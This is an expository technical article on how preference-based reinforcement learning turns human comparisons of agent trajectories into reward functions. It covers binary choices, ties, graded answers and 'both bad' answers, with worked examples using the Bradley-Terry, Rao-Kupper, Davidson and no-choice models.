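# Answer formats for trajectory comparisons beyond a binary choice

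## What does a binary comparison of two trajectories record, and what does it leave out?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. For example, it is not obvious what formula over a robot's sensor readings would identify a well-scrambled egg. But most people can watch two attempts and say which is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to many such judgments and then trains the agent on it.

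In most of this work, an evaluator chooses between two recordings. They could instead grade how much better one is or put several in order, but that takes more time and attention. Whether the extra detail is worth the effort depends first on how much information the binary choice already provides.

### From choices to a reward function

A trajectory is a recording of the sequence of states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Evaluators usually watch only a segment of a trajectory, shown as a short video clip. A reward model, now usually a neural network, gives each step of the clip a number, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's return, R. The reward gap, Δ, is the difference in return between the two clips being compared.

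People do not always choose the clip with the higher return. They misjudge, or look away, or press the wrong key. The standard allowance for this is the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(choose i) = exp(β·Rᵢ) / [sum over all options j of exp(β·Rⱼ)]

The factor β is the choice consistency. At β = 0 the evaluator picks at random, and as β grows the better clip wins almost every time. The calculations below set it to 1. With only two options the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R₁) leaves nothing but the gap:

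P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out this similarity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled the method up to deep neural networks.

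Suppose four clips show a simulated walking robot. The robot strides forward in clip A, shuffles forward at nearly the same pace in B and C, and topples backwards in D. Their true returns are A = 2.0, B = 1.0, C = 0.8 and D = −1.0. An evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model will answer as follows.

| Comparison | Reward gap Δ | Probability that the first clip wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.73 |
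| B against C | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 0.95 |

B against C is close to a coin toss. In a hundred such questions the evaluator would name the worse clip about 45 times.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted answers match the ones people gave. For a single comparison, write μ = 1 if the evaluator chose the first clip and μ = 0 if they chose the second, and write Δ̂ for the gap that the network currently assigns to the pair. The cross-entropy loss is

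loss = −μ·log σ(Δ̂) − (1 − μ)·log(1 − σ(Δ̂))

and training lowers its sum over all the comparisons collected. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ̂ is σ(Δ̂) − μ, the predicted probability minus the actual answer, so a surprising answer moves the network a good deal and an expected one hardly at all. Suppose an untrained network gives A and D the same return. The answer "A" then costs a loss of 0.69 and pushes the two returns apart with a slope of size 0.5. Once the network has the true gap of 3.0, the same answer costs 0.05 and has almost no effect, while the answer "D" would cost 3.05 and pull hard the other way.

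Once there is a reward model, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. The model scores each step in place of a hand-written reward, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total score. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the agent at the same time, and kept drawing new clips from the agent's current behaviour. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent could behave oddly. In the video game Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys.

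### The 2017 interface had four buttons

Contractors in those experiments saw two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and the down key for "can't tell" if they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as a label split equally between the two clips and left every "can't tell" out of the data.

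So practice, at least in this line of work, was never limited to a binary choice. Later descriptions often drop the extra answer options. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, presents the 2017 paper as the foundation for learning from binary feedback and allows only the labels 0 and 1. *PrefO2O* (2026), another robotics paper, keeps a third label for indifference. Both rely mainly on the Bradley-Terry model.

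The 2017 team also adjusted the formula to assume that one answer in ten was a random key press, because people slip at some constant rate however obvious the question is. The probability that clip 1 wins becomes 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05, which lowers the probability that A beats D from 0.95 to 0.91 and caps predictions at 0.95. Without a correction like this, a single slip on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss.

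A deeper assumption is that people judge a clip by adding up the reward inside it, which they may not do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites 2022 work by Knox and colleagues, who found that differences in regret (roughly, how far the behaviour fell short of the best available) predicted human answers better than differences in summed reward. The 2017 instructions pushed contractors towards summing by telling them to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. How well such instructions get people to judge this way is an open question, and it affects the richer answer formats as much as the binary one, since most of them also rely on summed reward.

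With 700 comparisons per task, the learned rewards trained simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward functions did. The team also tried replacing the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, which is more information than any human answer could contain, and fitted the reward model to those totals by squared error. On the simulated robots this did much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that the totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. A more informative answer evidently doesn't help if the training procedure handles it badly.

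### What one answer omits

Most obviously, a binary label omits the size of the gap. "A beats B" and "A beats D" get the same label, although the gap between A and D is three times the gap between A and B. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) objects that binary labels discard information about the strength of a preference. A single label does, but many labels on the same pair keep some of that information in the rate at which evaluators disagree. If 73 of a hundred evaluators choose A over B, the training loss is lowest where σ(Δ̂) = 0.73, which gives the correct gap of about 1.0.

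Recovering the gap this way requires many answers about the same or similar clips, and it works only if the evaluators' errors follow the softmax rule. A single answer "A" would push the predicted gap Δ̂ towards infinity, because the loss keeps falling as Δ̂ grows, unless contrary answers or regularization stopped it. An evaluator who never erred would reveal less about the size of the gap than a fallible one, because they would always give the same answer whether the gap was large or small. The simulated evaluators of 2017 never erred, yet their answers still trained good agents, presumably because a single reward function that has to order thousands of overlapping clips correctly has little room to get the gaps wrong.

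A comparison also does not record whether either clip is acceptable. Adding a constant c to every return leaves the gap between two clips unchanged, because (R₁ + c) − (R₂ + c) = R₁ − R₂. With more than two options, the factor exp(β·c) appears in every term of the softmax rule and cancels. If the four walking clips had returns of −8, −9, −9.2 and −11, every probability in the table would stay the same. The data look the same whether the robot is walking tolerably or damaging itself in all four. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method does not determine the overall level of the rewards, and they shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero.

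*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats an ambiguity in the data as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. By this test, an unknown constant added to the reward at each step is harmless when choosing the best policy in tasks of fixed length, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. The constant can matter when episodes vary in length, since adding 0.1 per step encourages the agent to keep an episode going and adding −0.1 encourages it to finish early. It also matters when someone wants to know whether the best policy found is good enough to use.

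For example, the 2017 instructions for the task of balancing a pendulum warned contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen down. Two failures therefore received the same label as two equally good successes. Simulated evaluators can leave such pairs unlabeled. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark in which the program that stands in for the human skips a comparison if the total reward of the segments falls below a threshold.

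A single comparison also leaves out every clip that was not in it. Four clips have 24 possible orders, and "A beats B" (taken as correct) rules out half of them but does not place C or D. A second answer, "C beats D", still leaves open whether the first pair is better than the second, and the reward model has to infer this from features the clips share. A comparison also does not record which part of a clip decided the answer. "A beats D" does not indicate that the topple, rather than the half-second before it, made D worse. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain the order of clips but do not uniquely identify the reward of each step, and has evaluators add labels for their reasons. Only adding more overall verdicts to choose from would not show which part of a clip mattered, because the evaluator would still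 be judging whole clips.

### Richer answers as choices from a larger set

Five formats go beyond the binary choice. With a tie, the evaluator says that two trajectories are about equally good, as they might well say of B and C. With a both-bad answer, they say that neither is acceptable. With a graded preference, they say which is better and by how much, in steps such as "slightly" and "much" or on a slider. In a best-of-K choice, they pick the best of K trajectories, and in a full ranking, they put all K in order. Bıyık's (2022) thesis on teaching robots, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, develops several of these formats, mainly because a comparison contains very little information relative to a demonstration, in which a person supplies an action at every step.

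Under the Bradley-Terry model, if an evaluator with a fixed β compared every pair of clips many times, the win rates would reveal the gap between any two clips, and the gaps would give the full order. Grades, best-of-K choices and rankings would then add nothing, so any advantage they have must come from reaching the same knowledge with fewer questions. The both-bad answer is an exception because it places clips relative to a standard of acceptability, which no number of pairwise choices can do.

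*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares learning from one noisy numerical score per trajectory with learning from pairwise choices. Its guarantees on the policy's shortfall have the same leading dependence on task length and number of trajectories, but differ in constants that depend on the choice model. A numerical score carries more information than a grade or a ranking, so grades and rankings would probably improve on binary choices by no more than a constant factor. A factor of two or three is still useful when each answer takes a person several seconds.

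Training on any of these answers requires a formula for the probability of each answer given the returns. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general method that treats whatever the person does as a noisy choice from a set of things they could have done. The modeller lists the options and then matches each one to a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, so that it has a return. The paper calls this matching rule a grounding. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each option. A binary comparison is the simplest case, where the options are the two clips and each clip is grounded in itself. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person compares two routes across a room, one over a rug and one around it. The choice is evidence about the rug but not about the goal, because both routes reach the goal.

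A best-of-K choice fits the recipe directly, with K clips in the set, and the Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of such choices. Other answers are harder to fit because a "tie" button or a grade such as "much better" is not a trajectory and has no return of its own. Jeon and colleagues met a similar difficulty with punishment, where a person marks a robot's behaviour as bad without showing an alternative. They assumed that the person was comparing the behaviour with what they had expected the robot to do. They claim only that their formalism fits many kinds of feedback, not all of them. For ties, grades and both-bad answers, the modeller has to add an assumption about when a person chooses each one.

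## How does an "equally good" answer become a training signal?

People who train reward models have handled ties by discarding the tied pair, splitting the label between the two clips, or changing the choice model so that a tie has its own probability.

### Discarding the tie or splitting it

Discarding ties is common in language-model training. The team behind Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, kept pairs in which one response was better or significantly better and dropped pairs of similar responses (cited in Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). This wastes judgments someone has already paid for. If evaluators call B and C a tie and the pair is dropped, their answer does nothing to stop the reward model from scoring C far above B.

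The half-and-half label sets μ = 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −½·log σ(Δ̂) − ½·log(1 − σ(Δ̂))

The loss for a tie has slope σ(Δ̂) − ½, which is zero only when the predicted gap Δ̂ is zero, so training on a tie draws the two predicted returns together. Christiano and colleagues (2017) stored ties as a label of ½ for each trajectory, and *SENIOR* (2025), a paper on preference-based reinforcement learning, includes the same label. *TasteRoute* (2026), which learns which video generator suits a request, equivalently counts a tie as half a win for each side.

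*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the cross-entropy loss for decided pairs but penalizes the squared gap, Δ̂², on tied ones. The penalty has a weight of 0.05 in most of the experiments, so its slope is 0.1·Δ̂. This slope is smaller than that of the half-and-half loss for gaps up to about 5 and larger for wider gaps, because the slope of the half-and-half loss never exceeds ½.

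Either loss teaches the model that tied clips have similar returns. Neither lets it predict how often people will answer "tie".

### Giving the tie a probability

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model in which a judge's senses are not sharp enough to detect small differences. The judge perceives the true gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold δ. With noise from the logistic distribution, which produces the Bradley-Terry model when there is no threshold, the three answers have these probabilities:

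P(clip 1 wins) = σ(Δ − δ)

P(clip 2 wins) = σ(−Δ − δ)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − δ) − σ(−Δ − δ)

Rao and Kupper wrote the model in terms of the two strengths and a parameter θ, which equals exp(δ). With returns in place of strengths, it reads:

P(clip 1 wins) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + θ·exp(R₂)]

P(clip 2 wins) = exp(R₂) / [exp(R₂) + θ·exp(R₁)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(clip 1 wins) · P(clip 2 wins)

When θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two clips with equal returns tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Suppose θ = 2 and clip B's true return is 0.2 higher than clip C's. The probability of "B" is then 1/(1 + 2·exp(−0.2)), or about 0.38, and the probability of "C" is 1/(1 + 2·exp(0.2)), or about 0.29, which leaves about 0.33 for "tie".

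Robotics has the same model under another name. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" answer to comparisons of two robot trajectories, with a "minimum perceivable difference" δ:

P(clip 1 wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁)]

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(clip 1 wins) · P(clip 2 wins)

Dividing the top and bottom of Rao and Kupper's first formula by exp(R₁) gives 1/[1 + θ·exp(R₂ − R₁)]. Substituting θ = exp(δ) turns this into the first line above and θ² − 1 into exp(2δ) − 1, so the two models are identical.

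Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970. He wanted the ratio of the two win probabilities to stay at exp(R₁)/exp(R₂), as it is in the Bradley-Terry model and is not in Rao and Kupper's. He also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Together these conditions give:

P(clip 1 wins) = exp(R₁) / D

P(clip 2 wins) = exp(R₂) / D

P(tie) = 2ν·exp((R₁ + R₂)/2) / D

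where D = exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + 2ν·exp((R₁ + R₂)/2)

The parameter ν has the same role as θ, and setting ν = 0 removes ties. Equal clips tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so ν = ½ gives the same tie probability as θ = 2 when the gap is zero. The models' predictions diverge as the gap widens.

| Comparison | Gap Δ | First clip wins (Rao-Kupper, θ = 2) | Second clip wins (Rao-Kupper) | Tie (Rao-Kupper) | Tie (Davidson, ν = ½) |
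|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Davidson's model predicts nearly three times as many ties as the other model between the striding robot and the toppling one. Enough answers on obvious pairs would show which model fits a given group of evaluators better.

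### How the half-and-half label relates to Rao and Kupper's model

The Rao-Kupper loss for a tie is the negative logarithm of its probability:

loss = −log(θ² − 1) − log σ(Δ̂ − δ) − log σ(−Δ̂ − δ)

The first term does not contain Δ̂ and drops out of the slope. Differentiating the other two gives

slope = σ(Δ̂ + δ) + σ(Δ̂ − δ) − 1

and as δ goes to zero this becomes 2σ(Δ̂) − 1, exactly twice the half-and-half slope of σ(Δ̂) − ½. (The loss itself grows without limit, because ties become impossible at δ = 0, but the slope is all that training uses.) In this limit a tie counts as one full vote for each clip, where the half-and-half label counts half a vote for each. The common practice is therefore Rao and Kupper's model with a vanishingly small threshold and ties at half weight.

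A threshold fitted to the data also changes how much a win counts. The loss for a win by clip 1 is −log σ(Δ̂ − δ). When the predicted gap is zero, this loss has a slope of size 0.67 at θ = 2, compared with 0.5 under Bradley-Terry, so it pushes the predicted returns apart more strongly. A win is stronger evidence when the evaluator could have said "tie". As θ grows, ties shrink small predicted gaps less strongly, since an evaluator with a high threshold will often call a tie when there is a real but modest difference. The frequency of ties among similar clips determines δ, and the fitted model can then predict which new pairs people will judge equal.

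Many projects choose a value for the tie parameter. Chen and colleagues set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equal items tie half the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, sets its equivalent of θ to 5, which assumes that equal videos tie two times in three. If evaluators choose ties less often than that, training will overestimate the quality gap behind every win. *Tether the Subject, Release the Scene* (2026), which compares video generators, instead fits Davidson's tie parameter by maximum likelihood, separately for each evaluation criterion.

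Chen and colleagues tested the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Translation quality fell when they gave DPO the tied pairs with the slightly higher-scoring version marked as the winner. It did not fall when they used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss on the same pairs, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point than one trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone.

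On new pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs assigned tied pairs an average gap near zero, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. It predicted large gaps in both directions for pairs that were equal by construction. Training with the Rao-Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. These results show that a tie should not be recorded as a win. The half-and-half label also pulls the gap to zero but was not among the methods compared, so the results don't show whether a tie model beats it.

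### Does forcing a choice distort the learned gaps?

Many preference datasets contain no ties because the evaluators had no way to give one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that this distorts the strength of the learned preferences. They suppose that people follow Rao and Kupper's model and that anyone who would have said "tie" picks a side at random when forced. Clip 1 then wins with probability P(clip 1 wins) + ½·P(tie). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to an unlimited number of such answers learns the gap

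Δ̂ = Δ + log{[2θ + (1 + θ²)·exp(−Δ)] / [1 + θ² + 2θ·exp(−Δ)]}

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks every gap. The reduction is at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

The same formula applies to the half-and-half label, because a tie split equally contributes the same on average as a coin toss. Discarding ties errs in the other direction, because only the answers that cleared the threshold remain. With θ = 2, the results for the three pairs are as follows.

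| Comparison | True gap | Learned from random forced choices or half-and-half labels | Learned after discarding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 2.80 | 3.62 |

If people follow Davidson's model instead, discarding ties doesn't distort the gaps, because the ratio of wins to losses is still exp(Δ). The half-and-half label, however, shrinks the gap between A and D to 1.93 when ν = ½. So the safest simple treatment depends on which model of ties is right.

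Shrinking every reward gap by the same proportion would not harm an agent trained on the rewards alone, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. At θ = 2, the forced choices shrink each gap in the table by 7 to 11 percent, which is close to uniform. At θ = 5, they shrink the gaps by 28 to 44 percent, and the smallest gaps lose the largest share. Shrinkage matters more in language-model training, which usually weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the size of the reward affects the outcome.

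The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people choose at random when forced to pick between clips they would call a tie. In Rao and Kupper's account, a person who says "tie" has still perceived a small gap. If people follow that faint impression when forced, they choose clip 1 with probability σ(Δ), as Bradley-Terry assumes, and the bias disappears. Whether they guess or follow the impression is an empirical question. Some experimenters instead give people a rule for close pairs. *S-EPOA* (2024) required people to choose between clips of a simulated running animal and told them to pick the one that covered more distance if the speeds were similar. Such a rule removes the guessing but adds a second criterion to the reward on the closest pairs.

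Liu, Ge and Zhu experimented only with language-model responses and synthetic data, not trajectories. In a simulation with a known reward function and answers generated by the tie model, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit had a larger average error in estimating the true gaps than the tie-aware fit, by 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. They then applied their formula in reverse to correct a real dataset of human choices without ties. With the correction, a small language model's accuracy in predicting held-out choices rose from 53 to 60 percent at θ = 5. A larger model trained with the correction won 56 percent of decided comparisons against plain DPO with one language model as judge, and 54 percent with another. However, the correction changes the margin that DPO requires between the two responses, and that alone might help even if people had not been guessing.

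Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels for their last experiment, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen2 found 3,553. The advantage of the tie-aware method grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when the data contained only ties. That is an odd setting for a comparison, because a model trained with the tie-aware method only on ties learns little except to stay near its starting point, while the model it is compared with trains on nearly arbitrary choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

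Language models are poor at recognizing ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge pairs of responses that people had already compared. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25 percent of the single-turn queries ties, even counting cases where both responses were poor, and it often picked a winner where people had not.

Later work on video does use human labels. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) adopted a tie model because plain Bradley-Terry training gave many tied pairs sizeable reward gaps, and *Reward Lightning* gives the same reason. This supports recording ties, but the theorem concerns a different problem, the shrinkage caused by guesses in the data. The spurious gaps arise when the training loss has no term for ties, so the model can give tied pairs any gap, as in the translation experiments. To test the theorem, researchers would need to show the same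 people the same clips with and without a tie button and compare the gaps learned from each.

### What the "About Equal" option did in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues tested their option on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions, had simulated users answer according to the model with δ = 1, and measured how closely the learned reward weights matched the true ones. The program used one of two rules to choose each question. It picked either the question expected to yield the most information about the reward or, under the rule called volume removal, the one expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions.

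The tie option partly fixes a flaw in volume removal. Without that option, volume removal scores a question highest when it shows the user the same trajectory twice, because the user is then equally likely to pick either one, whatever they prefer. Once the user can answer "about equal", identical trajectories no longer score highest. The information rule doesn't have this flaw, and learning was faster with it than with volume removal, with or without the tie option.

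Users with the tie option also gave fewer wrong answers, partly because ties replace some answers of both kinds. With B against C, a tie option at θ = 2 cuts wrong answers from 45 to 29 in a hundred and correct answers from 55 to 38. To find out whether the ties were useful, the team reran the simulations, ignoring every "about equal" response. Learning was slower in three of the four tasks and barely changed in the fourth, so the gain came partly from the information in the ties.

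The option still helped when the program had to estimate δ for users whose thresholds ranged from 0 to 2, though less than when δ was given. But every simulated user answered according to the model that the program assumed. The real participants, 15 for the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot, could give only strict choices. They were also asked whether they could tell the trajectories apart, and volume removal produced several questions in which they could not.

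Liu, Xu and colleagues tested ties in full reinforcement learning on ten simulated movement and manipulation tasks. A program served as the evaluator and declared a tie whenever the true returns of two segments differed by less than a threshold. The threshold was a tenth of the average return scaled to the segment's length. The researchers added the squared-gap penalty to four existing algorithms and reported an average gain of 27 percent over eight of the tasks.

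The percentage gains on the other two tasks were very large, but they were measured from very low baselines. In one task, an agent must bring a ball to a target, and more than 95 percent of the answers were ties. The four algorithms scored between 0.8 and 1.6 without the penalty and between 165 and 718 with it, compared with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward. In the other, a hopping robot's score improved by an average of 3,188 percent but reached at most 43, compared with 254 for training on the true reward. Gains were generally larger where ties were more common, but training on ties alone was less effective than training on decided answers alone. As in the earlier simulations, the evaluator declared a tie only when the difference was within its threshold, never because it had missed a larger one.

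### One button, several reasons to press it

People say "tie" for different reasons. An evaluator may find both clips equally good, or suspect a difference too small to make out. They may also see an obvious difference, such as one robot walking faster and the other more steadily, but be unable to decide which matters more. Training should pull the clips' returns together only when the clips are equal or nearly so. In the speed and steadiness example, the returns could be far apart if the evaluator thought it through, so a label that sets the gap to zero would be a mistake.

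Datasets don't clearly separate the reasons for an "equally good" answer. *SENIOR* splits the preference evenly between two trajectories labeled "incomparable", while the corresponding label in *PrefO2O* means indifference. The 2017 experiments made one useful distinction by leaving "can't tell" answers out of training. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a video reward model on ties only when both samples are good, to keep the model from assigning very different scores to good videos.

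*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) studied ties in votes where people compare answers from anonymous language models. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. Rating systems did better when they ignored ties than when they updated on every vote. When two models both answer an easy question correctly, we learn little from the tie about which model is stronger, but it is still good evidence that the two answers deserve similar rewards. The finding therefore counts more against using ties to rate whole models than against using them to train a reward on individual clips.

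The main argument against a tie button is that people will press it to avoid the effort of a close comparison. A forced choice may reveal a slight preference that a tie would hide. But it cannot create a preference that the evaluator doesn't have, and evaluators are most likely to be guessing on the most closely matched pairs.

Of the votes on language-model answers analysed by *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 percent were ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad", so voters declined to name a winner more than a third of the time. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they were avoiding a choice or had no preference, because the rate depends on how similar the answers were.

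Pairs with an obvious winner can help separate ties that reflect close calls from ties given carelessly. When the gap is 6, twice the gap between A and D, Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2 predicts ties less than 1 percent of the time, and Davidson's with ν = ½ predicts them about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who calls a fifth of such pairs ties is probably not looking closely. If someone presses "tie" on one question in five regardless of the clips and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, treating their ties as half-and-half labels shrinks the learned gap between A and D from 3.0 to 1.8. Discarding those ties recovers the full 3.0.

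## What can be learned when the evaluator says that both trajectories are bad?

An evaluator who watches a robot topple backwards in one clip and fall on its side in the other may press "tie" only because both attempts are bad. Some interfaces have a separate button for two bad attempts. Others have one for "can't compare" or "skip". Researchers often treat these answers alike, although they imply different things about the returns.

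| Answer | What it implies about the returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | Both are below the level the evaluator accepts | The gap, which may be large |
| Can't compare | The gap is small, if the clips looked too similar | The level, and also the gap if the clips were good in different ways |
| Skip | Nothing, unless the reason for skipping is known | The level and the gap |

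Even careful instructions can blur the difference between "both are bad" and a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments on language-model responses, reserves "Neither response is valid" for egregious failures, where both responses score 1 or 2 for helpfulness. Annotators who choose it must begin their explanation by writing that one response is "as unhelpful as" the other. This turns a both-bad answer into a tie, even if one response scored 1 and the other 2.

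### The simulated evaluator that skips

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated evaluators for testing preference-based reinforcement learning. Each one is a short program with access to the true returns. If even the better of the two segments has a return below a skip threshold, the program labels the pair incomparable and the training procedure discards it. Otherwise, the program labels the pair a tie if the returns differ by less than a second threshold, and picks a winner by the Bradley-Terry rule if they differ by more. Other settings make the program favor the end of a segment or give some wrong answers.

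The experiments changed one setting at a time. The "Skip" evaluator made no errors, and it skipped a pair only if both segments earned less than a tenth of the current agent's average for a segment. If the agent earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, for example, an average 50-step segment earns 25 points and the threshold is 2.5. Because the threshold depends on the agent's own average, an agent that performed consistently badly would cause almost no skips.

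Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Skip evaluator but often did poorly when the evaluator gave wrong answers. On hard tasks such as walking on four legs, agents learned better from the Skip evaluator than from one that answered every question correctly. One possible reason is that an error-free evaluator picks a winner even when two nearly worthless segments differ only slightly, and training on that label separates their predicted returns as strongly as training on any other.

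This result is weak evidence about "both bad" answers from humans. If rewards cannot go below zero, two segments that both earn less than 2.5 also differ by less than 2.5, so the skipped pairs have similar rewards as well as low ones. A person with a higher standard would also reject pairs whose rewards differ widely.

### What discarding the answer removes

Suppose an error-free evaluator rejects any pair of walking clips in which neither return reaches 1.5. Of four clips, only A, in which the robot strides, reaches that threshold, with a return of 2.0. The evaluator therefore rejects B against C, B against D and C against D, and compares only the three pairs that contain A. These comparisons show that striding is better than shuffling forward (B and C) or toppling (D), but they give no direct evidence that shuffling is better than toppling. A reward model could give B, C and D the same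 return and still fit the data perfectly. An agent that cannot yet stride would then get no more reward for shuffling than for falling over.

Discarding these comparisons is nevertheless common. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves out every "both bad" vote from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that an earlier HelpSteer dataset also excluded pairs that annotators had marked as invalid. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* instead counts a both-bad vote as half a win for each model. The choice hardly matters for rating whole models, since ratings computed from decisive votes alone had a correlation of 0.999 with the paper's main ratings. But those ratings average over many votes, whereas a reward model has to accurately estimate the difference in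 reward between individual clips that people may compare only once.

"Can't compare" answers can be useful even when they are left out of the reward model's training data. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) left pairs that were "too similar to compare" out of reward learning but used them to train a second network, which represents each trajectory as a point in space. Training moved the points for indistinguishable segments together and the points for clearly different ones apart. The program then favored questions about pairs of segments whose points were about as far apart as is typical for pairs with clear answers.

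With simulated evaluators, this method had the highest average score on all nine tasks at a skip rate of 0.5, and on eight of the nine at 0.7. Some of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. The method used the decided answers as well as the skipped pairs to arrange the points, so these scores don't show how much the skipped pairs contributed. Treating both-bad pairs the same way would be a mistake, because two failures need not resemble each other.

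### Giving "neither" a utility of its own

Economists and market researchers have long had to model people who reject everything on offer, because a shopper can always leave without buying. Their discrete choice models add an outside option, often called the no-choice option, with its own utility u₀. It competes with the products under the softmax rule. For two clips, the model is:

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / D

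P(clip 2) = exp(R₂) / D

P(neither) = exp(u₀) / D

where D = exp(u₀) + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)

With u₀ = 1.5, the walking clips give these probabilities.

| Pair | First clip | Second clip | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| A and D | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| B and C | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| C and D | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

Rho and Lee use this model to train a reward model for language-model responses, and they point out that it fixes the level of the rewards. Dividing the first formula by the third and taking logarithms gives

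R₁ − u₀ = log P(clip 1) − log P(neither)

For A against B, log(0.51/0.31) is 0.5, which is how far A's return of 2.0 is above u₀. If all four returns were 10 lower, ordinary comparisons would look the same, but with u₀ still at 1.5, evaluators would answer "neither" more than 99.9 percent of the time for every pair. The usual convention sets u₀ to zero, which shifts the returns to 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B, −0.7 for C and −2.5 for D. A positive return then means that the clip is acceptable.

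During training, a "neither" answer lowers both predicted returns. The slope of the training loss with respect to each return equals the predicted probability of choosing that clip. If the model already predicts the correct returns for C and D, the slopes are 0.31 and 0.05. C's return falls faster because its higher predicted return gave it a higher probability of being chosen.

Counting the same answers as half-and-half ties would give C 0.63 of the votes (0.31 plus half of 0.63), and a Bradley-Terry model would then learn a gap of 0.54 between C and D instead of 1.8.

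Rho and Lee warn against discarding some of the "neither" answers when there are a great many of them. Discarding half doubles the odds of choosing each clip over "neither", which adds log 2, or 0.69, to every return measured from u₀. B would move from −0.5 to 0.19 and appear acceptable.

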